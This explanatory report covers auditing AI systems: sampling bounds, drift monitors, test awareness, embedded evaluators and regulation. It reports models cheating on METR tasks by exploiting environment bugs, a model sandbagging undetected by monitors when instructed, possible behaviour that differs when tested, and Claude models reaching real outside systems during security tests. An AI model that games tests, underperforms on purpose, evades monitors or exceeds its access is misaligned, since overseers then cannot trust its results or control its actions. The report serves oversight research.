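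OpenAI's own clean results may reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test with a planted temptation to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI partly answers this in its system card, saying that most of this reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, not about the planted temptation. The written reasoning alone can't confirm either interpretation, and OpenAI has warned that models may stop writing such thoughts down legibly.

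### Deliberate underperformance and cheating

A model that recognizes a test of its abilities might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine any claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. Taylor and colleagues' blind exercise shows how hard sandbagging can be to detect from outside.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI has since reported that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra tends to underperform without being told to, but it means that clean-looking reasoning no longer rules out deliberate underperformance.

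METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a human expert) that it completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

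| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often Sol finished the work honestly, but it may understate what Sol could do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. If cheating counts as success, the score includes work Sol did not do. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

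METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring and its practice of not training against the chain of thought had exposed this behaviour, they would probably expose worse tendencies too. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the misbehaviour OpenAI caught may have been the easiest to catch. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It also said that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle the matter.

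Astra came out about two months later and closely fits that description. It misbehaved less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, and its reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour when it occurred. Better training would explain the drop in misbehaviour, and OpenAI has evidence for that explanation, but the tests cannot exclude the possibility that Astra behaves differently when it is being tested.

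OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Tests built from real traffic

For Claim A, the best remedy is to judge past conversations. When an auditor draws 29,956 records from September's log, the assistant has already answered each one before anyone chose it, so it had no test to recognize. If none contains a failure, Claim A is confirmed for September, even if the assistant behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test. The auditor still has to assume that the log is complete and the judge is reliable. The result does not cover triggers that did not come up in September.

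No such log exists before release, so developers replay old conversations with the new model. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, generating a new final turn for each. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replays and Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. These rates are far below those in Apollo's tests, although the settings differ in many ways. The replays were imperfect, partly because another model had to simulate the tools. When a judge model compared each replay by Astra with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time.

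OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays, or 0.063 percent, and in 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so mentions of testing do not explain the improvement. But an auditor who wanted an upper bound would have to treat the roughly 5,200 replays in which Astra mentioned a test as undecided. If Astra would have seriously misbehaved in all of them in real use, the rate would be about 9.7 percent, some 150 times the measured rate. Even if it would have done so in only 1 percent of them, the count of 34 could more than double.

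### Inspecting the model's internals

White-box access also lets auditors detect test awareness that the model does not express and check whether it affects behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal features linked to test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. An auditor could run the same dosage questions normally and then with those features suppressed. If dangerous replies rose from 0.1 to 2 percent, the lower figure would be a poor guide to real use.

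An unchanged rate would be some reassurance, provided the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested and did not disturb the model in other ways. The auditor can check that the awareness is gone on transcripts where the model normally recognizes a test, but only for the kinds of awareness that researchers know how to measure. A probe trained on obvious tests may miss a subtler cue. The results on undetectable backdoors apply even to inspectors with the full weights, so a clean inspection is evidence about known kinds of hidden behaviour but cannot rule out every kind.

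### Training records

Training records can show whether the model has seen the test questions. They can also show whether the developer rewarded it for passing similar tests or penalized it for writing down suspicious thoughts, either of which would make good test behaviour less informative. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on such matters, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The auditor has to assume that the answers are true and the records complete.

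In principle, cryptography could remove part of that assumption. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had carried out an agreed training procedure correctly, including its random choices, because tampering with those choices is enough to plant some backdoors. This would take substantial resources, and both sides must first agree on the procedure. Developers of frontier models design their own procedures, and a bad procedure can still produce a model that behaves well only in tests, even when followed correctly.

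### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers the inputs people actually send, including those no tester thought of. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. Even a poor monitor can find a common trigger quickly. With the pharmacy header, the medical assistant would fail 100,000 times a day, and a monitor that caught 1 failure in 1,000 would raise about 100 correct alarms on the first day. If the trigger appeared in 1 conversation in 10 million, the same monitor would take almost three years on average to catch a failure.

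Monitoring therefore works best against the large gap between test and use in Srivastava's passive case, but the first failures still affect real people. When a monitor raises few or no alerts, the auditor can set an upper bound on failures only by also knowing what share of them the monitor misses. A miss rate measured on planted examples may be too low for a model whose reasoning reveals less. If later models continue the decline OpenAI saw in Astra, the company expects to soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

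## Keeping the result valid after release

An auditor can correctly confirm Claim A for September and find it false in October, even though the model hasn't changed. The users may change, for instance when a hospital starts recommending the medical assistant to parents of diabetic children, and those parents ask the questions it answers worst. People also learn to misuse the model. Suppose a jailbreak that always produces dangerous dosage advice appears in 1 conversation in 10 million. If somebody posts it on a popular forum and its share rises to 1 in 1,000, the failure rate is at least ten times Claim A's limit.

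The developer also changes the product after release, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gives examples from 2025. In three incidents, the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts, which its developer blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to one model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should monitor a deployed system continuously instead of relying on tests before release.

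New users cannot make Claim B false, and a proof of it would remain valid however traffic changed. A search that found no violations becomes outdated sooner, because it covered only the attacks known at the time.

### Carrying a bound to new traffic

Suppose the model, its settings and the judge stay the same, so each input fails as often as before and only the mix of inputs changes. The total variation distance d between the old and new traffic is the share of the old traffic that somebody would have to replace to turn it into the new. At worst, every replaced conversation was harmless and every new one fails, so

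new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If no input is more than r times as common as before, no input can contribute more than r times as many failures. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ r × old failure rate

For Claim A, a d of 1 percent gives a bound of 1.01 percent, which is useless because it is 101 times the limit. With r = 5, the bound is 5 in 10,000. For Claim A to hold after a fivefold shift, the auditor would need a September bound of 1 in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 clean conversations.

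The first formula is loose because it allows for the worst case, which can happen. If 1 percent of October's conversations are of a new kind on which the model always fails, the failure rate is about 1 percent. The second formula does not cover that case, because a kind of input that never occurred before makes r infinite.

An auditor can try to measure d and r by sorting both months' conversations into categories. If insulin questions rise from 1 to 3 percent of traffic, d is at least 2 percent and r is at least 3. The true values could be higher, because the mix can also change within a category. If parents stop mentioning the last insulin dose, the number of insulin questions stays the same while failures increase. Category counts can therefore show that a bound has expired, but not that it still holds. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026),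 which uses the first formula for a tool that flags AI-written text, likewise warns that a small sample of new documents cannot certify d unless something restricts what the documents can be.

Once October's traffic exists, the auditor no longer needs either number, because a fresh random sample of 29,956 conversations confirms Claim A for October directly if all of them are clean. The formulas are mainly useful before release and between re-tests, when r can serve as an expiry condition. The auditor assumes that no input becomes more than five times as common, and withdraws the result if any category does.

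### What recent certificates assume

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, measure the shift by how far the inputs move. Their bound is

new risk ≤ old risk + ρ × L

where ρ is the average distance that the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones (the Wasserstein distance), and L limits how fast the model's error can change as an input moves. They assume that ρ is known or estimated with a stated confidence, that verification tools can compute L from the weights, and that the right answer to any given input stays the same.

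The proof has a gap because it also assumes that different inputs have the same right answer. If a model recommends one fixed dose to everybody, its output never changes, so L is zero and the formula implies that new traffic cannot affect the failure rate. But if that dose is right for adults and dangerous for children, and the users change from adults to children, the failure rate goes from 0 to 100 percent. A correct bound would also need a limit on how fast the right answer changes between inputs, and in a dosage question, changing one word can change the right answer.

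Other recent certificates are narrower. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the total variation formula to a model that may decline to answer, but the bound holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular calibrated system may exceed it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies a judge for one combination of model, randomness settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. Changing any of these requires a new calculation on labelled examples from the new combination.

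*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a change in the mix of questions affects systems that answer only when confident. The target was for 90 percent of the answers given to be correct. When questions outside the system's subject rose to 30 percent of the traffic, only 75.3 percent of its answers were correct. Reweighting the old data by the exact change in the mix raised this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of questions.

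Reweighting cannot help when the inputs stay the same and the right answers change. If a drug reference lowers a maximum dose in October, the same replies to the same questions become failures, even though d is 0 and r is 1. In the researchers' tests, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases caught a small shift of this kind only 11.3 percent of the time.

Methods that keep adjusting during use can stay within an error limit better than methods calibrated in advance. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports tests in which the order of the questions made the difficulty change over time. Several methods calibrated in advance exceeded their error limit in all ten runs of some tests, and in one test with a 5 percent limit the error reached 14.6 percent. The paper's own method, which updates its evidence after each answer, did not exceed the limit in any run.

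### Looking every day without raising false alarms

An auditor who monitors a product continuously checks the results many times, but an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test at the 5 percent level raised a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed when it was repeated after every new observation. Repeated testing can also favour the developer, because a model just over Claim A's limit has a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly tests.

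*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a betting test to check whether a deployed model treats two groups alike. The auditor's stake is again an e-process, so as long as the model treats the groups alike, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. With this test, halving the difference between the groups makes it take at least about four times as long to detect.

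For Claim A, the auditor could judge 1,000 random conversations a day and bet that the failure rate is 5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5, and each clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.9996. If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, the stake takes an average of between 7,400 and 11,400 conversations to reach 20, or 7 to 11 days. During that time, the assistant gives dangerous advice in about 5,000 conversations a day.

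This bet is slow to detect a decline that follows a long good period. After 30 days without a failure, the stake has shrunk to about 6 millionths, and at the bad rate it would take roughly another month to get back to 1. The auditor can start a new bet every month, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With twelve bets a year, an alarm threshold of 240 for each keeps the total chance at 5 percent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that restarts constantly without dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts. The paper states that the monitor had a low false alarm rate in tests but has no proven limit on false alarms over a long period.

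The lack of an alarm does not confirm Claim A, since the stake may not have grown enough yet to trigger one. A month of the same daily samples provides the 30,000 conversations needed for the exact binomial test, which can confirm Claim A separately.

The judge can change too, so Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples at regular intervals. Because the examples never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge without notifying the monitor, the monitor attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify as the cause because it also made the product look worse, but the monitor was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

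### Comparing the product with the audited version

A monitor can also look for any change in behaviour since the audit. An early method of this kind, from October 2024, comes from Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor gives the same prompts to the audited model and the current one and scores both replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on the difference:

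new stake = old stake × [1 + φ(audited model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε

Here φ is the network's output, and ε is a tolerance for harmless change. An auditor who wants to detect any change sets ε to 0.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, almost 80 percent of tests detected even the least altered versions using up to 2,000 replies, and more heavily altered versions needed fewer replies. When nothing had changed, fewer than 4 percent of tests raised an alarm. In a comparison of translation quality, 100 samples were enough to distinguish two different models in nearly all of 32 runs.

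Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. With a few hundred replies, it would also miss a rise in dangerous dosage advice from 1 to 2 in 10,000, unless the other replies changed as well. The test takes little effort to run and is best used as a warning that a full audit is due.

Its successors cost even less but reveal less about what changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and compares the average log probabilities of the reply's first token. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach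 on one large marketplace provide these probabilities.

The 2026 method needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between them, and a tiny change in the weights makes it favor one. The researchers sent up to five such prompts, three times each, to 53 services every day for 23 days, and detected lasting changes in eight. One of these changes occurred because the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model, according to its public log.

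An alarm from either method means the service changed, possibly for the better. Neither method can replace proof of which version ran.

### Monitors that never stopped firing

The false-alarm guarantee depends on assumptions that real data can break. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a betting monitor on five real forecasting streams, including weather, traffic and electricity. The monitor compared each new forecast error with recent ones and bet that the errors had changed. Its guarantee assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely.

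All 135 runs on clean data raised at least one alarm. If the errors had been exchangeable, the textbook guarantee would have allowed alarms in about 7 of those runs. The same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, so a fault in the program did not cause the alarms on clean data.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the cause of the alarms to overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the values used to score them. In a simulation where nothing changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. Scoring only forecasts that did not overlap greatly reduced the alarms on the real streams.

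"Clean" here means that the researchers had not corrupted the data, but the real streams may well have changed over time. Some alarms may therefore have correctly detected that the errors were not exchangeable, but this did not mean that anything harmful had happened. The automatic response itself did harm, raising one model's final error on the weather stream from 0.36 to about 3.

A monitor of the medical assistant could fail in the same way. Successive replies in one conversation share most of their text, and Sunday's questions differ from Monday's every week. An auditor can avoid both problems by drawing conversations at random from each day's log and betting against the claim that the failure rate is within the limit, rather than the claim that the data haven't changed. The bet then tests only whether the day's failure rate is within the limit, however the questions vary. Han and Qu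 also recommend testing each monitor, exactly as deployed, on data where nothing has changed, and reporting how often it raises a false alarm.

### Auditing an update

A developer usually cannot apply an old result to a new version by arguing that little has changed. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so a test that requires the old and new versions to agree almost everywhere would reject it. The paper instead proposes certifying that an update stays within a declared range of changes.

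If the product enforces such a range, the auditor can test far fewer conversations. Suppose release 13 answers only questions about children's insulin, which make up 1 percent of traffic, and release 12 answers everything else. Suppose the original audit covered about 73,800 clean conversations, enough to bound release 12's failure rate at 0.5 in 10,000 with 97.5 percent confidence. Release 13 may then fail in up to 0.5 percent of insulin conversations without breaking Claim A. The auditor can confirm this, also at 97.5 percent confidence, with 736 clean insulin conversations instead of 29,956 conversations of all kinds.

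Limits on how an update may change the weights are a weaker basis for reusing a result. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a new model differs from a trusted one only by an allowed kind of update, such as one that alters few weights. Such a proof does not bound the new model's failure rate. Richter and colleagues note that fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model less safe.

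A small change in a model's replies to ordinary prompts does not guarantee that its worst-case risk has stayed the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained models that had to keep a password secret. One training method lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk, but changed the models' replies to ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much. A change that raised the risk could be just as hard to detect from ordinary prompts.

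### When a result expires

An audit report can list its expiry conditions in advance. For the medical assistant, they might be these.

| Change | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, system prompt, filter, tools or randomness settings for all users | Void at once | Void at once, including any proof |
| New version for one enforced category of questions | Re-test that category | Re-test that category |
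| New chips or serving software, same weights | Re-test a sample, and void if replies differ beyond normal variation | Re-run the worst known prompts, and redo any proof that depends on rounding |
| New judge or drug reference | Judge the stored sample again | Judge the stored replies again |
| New group of users, or a category more than r times as common | Sample the new traffic | Still valid |
| New method of attack | Sample the new traffic | Search again, unless a proof covers every prompt |

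After a change that voids the result, the auditor should first try the prompts that broke earlier versions, since one of them may settle Claim B within an hour.

To apply these conditions, the auditor needs a dated record of every change to the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, settings and judge, with a hash of each version and the share of traffic it served. The developer should also keep the judged sample, the monthly category counts, and every alarm with the staff's response to it. It should keep the audited version runnable so that its behaviour can be compared with that of later versions.

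Without these records, the auditor may not know which version produced a reply. If 5 percent of September's conversations went to a trial of release 13 and the log does not show which, even a sample of 29,956 with no failures bounds release 13's failure rate only at about 2 in 1,000, 20 times Claim A's limit.

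## What auditors of frontier models have been able to confirm

Frontier developers' claims about catastrophic risk are much less precise than the numerical claims made by the medical assistant's developer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on investigations for the nonprofit evaluator METR, calls them "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. METR's review of one such claim, from October 20, 2026, shows what an outside auditor can and cannot establish.

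### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on August 14 and covers the company's models up to July 15. It concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had said very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument centres on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and consists of eight claims:

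1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds.
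6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from the unknown kind that appears everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

For Claim 3, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment, which is a set of tests and investigations of the models' behaviour. By Anthropic's own rating, none of the four is enough alone, since two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

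That step depends on how well each kind of evidence would expose a bad model. Suppose the evidence other than the alignment assessment leaves a 10 percent probability of severe hidden misalignment. If the assessment would catch 90 percent of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.1 percent. If it would catch only half of them, the probability is still 5.3 percent. METR had raised this issue in a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, where its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was (METR, 2026).

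Claims 5 and 6 depend on Anthropic's controls over its own use of the models. Automated monitors review transcripts afterwards, sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) limit what a model can reach, reviewers check code changes, and classifiers block some actions. An auditor can't simply multiply the chance that a model is misaligned by the chance that these controls fail, because a model that hid its aims from the alignment assessment would probably be better than average at hiding them from a monitor.

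Anthropic lists four main limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

None of the eight claims is an every-input, group or traffic claim. Anthropic specifies the models and the date, but "low" and "unlikely" don't set a limit on the failure rate, so no number of clean transcripts could confirm them. Attaching a probability to "unlikely" would not help much, because it would be a degree of belief about a few particular models, while a random sample measures how often something happens.

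### What METR agreed with

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version leaves out. The reviewers did not test the models for it, and they describe it as relatively lightweight.

The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

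METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. An agreement that rests on limited capabilities also soon becomes outdated, because each new model is likely to be more capable. The review appeared more than three months after the July 15 cut-off, and it can't be applied to a model Anthropic finished in between.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of them to the conclusions. A veto can mislead readers even when nobody uses it, because they see only the reviews that the developer allowed. The same problem arises when a developer runs five tests and reports only the best. The published review was sharply critical, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not filtering for praise.

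METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's February report, about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The strength of that lack of reports as evidence depends on how likely such a report would have been if the model had automated one.

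### Evidence that readers cannot see

In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This time the company supplied a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

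Readers have little means of judging who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

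METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because a reader has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, whereas a certificate would not require trust in either.

Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

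Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. The argument is persuasive for evidence about safety, but it is harder to apply to a study of research speed, where the most informative facts may be the ones competitors most want.

### An incident found while preparing for an auditor

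An audit can reveal a failure before the auditor has examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

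Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while assembling material for METR and found the fourth case in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

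Finding all four known cases is weak evidence about the scan's sensitivity. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the scan catches at least 47 percent of them. But the sample was not random, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and an incident with a different cause might leave different traces.

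The August Risk Report also describes a case where part of the deployed system lacked a safeguard. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. An auditor testing the filtered product during those months would have learned nothing about these conversations.

### Current terms of access

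Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but can still require some redactions.

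OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access differs, but all of it is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Engagement | What the auditor can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR's team at Anthropic since October | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Some redactions, no veto |
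| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Redactions, and restrictions on what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. Two are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that strong tests do not elicit it. To confirm either, Apollo would need to know how much subversion the monitors or tests miss. A third claim is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This is the easiest to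 quantify, because Apollo could plant examples and count how many the monitors catch. The remaining claim is that training did not reward subversion, which Apollo has to assess largely from training records.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

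The restriction on Transluce is more serious for the public. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

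Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

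### Whether METR is independent enough

The harshest criticism, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), came before Anthropic announced its new terms. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check and gives several reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR was also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation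 programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but acknowledges having no proof. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Anthropic's October announcement meets part of this by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and by removing the veto. METR's reviews also call Anthropic's evidence inadequate and dispute its view of the early warning threshold, which one would not expect from a captured auditor. But neither point answers the objection about power, because Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a critical report. The comparison with bank supervisors therefore fails, even if every METR employee is impartial.

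Whether an auditor is too small depends on the task. Six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, but they could draw and check a random sample of transcripts. An auditor who tests a precise claim needs far fewer staff than one who has to assess a whole company.

### What law and the White House accord require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also commit to outside evaluations, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

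California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires disclosure but not an audit. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds set a minimum severity without limiting how often a model may cause such an incident.

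Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its own commitments under the accord. A company can keep such a pledge without making any claim that an auditor could refute.

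The EU's Act and code, the California law and the pledge to work with auditors do not set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a statistical test. An auditor who wants a clear verdict has to take the maximum failure rate, the judge and the confidence level from the developer's claim, or negotiate them before the test.

### An audit opinion on the medical assistant

Once those details are settled, an opinion can be short. Suppose the auditor of the medical assistant draws 300,000 conversations at random from September's log. A model judge screens them, and pharmacists read the roughly 300 it flags and confirm nine failures. In a separate test, the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. For Claim B, the auditor has the earlier search, in which the worst prompt found gave 24 dangerous replies out of 4,000, but no proof that covers every prompt.

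| | Claim A: at most 1 conversation in 10,000 | Claim B: no prompt above 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Confirmed for September | Undecided |
| Bound | At most 0.78 failures in 10,000 conversations | The worst prompt fails at least 0.35 percent of the time, and there is no useful upper bound |
| Assumptions | The log is complete, the pharmacists are right about flagged conversations, and the known failures resemble real ones | The replies came from release 12 with customers' settings, and the pharmacists judged them correctly |
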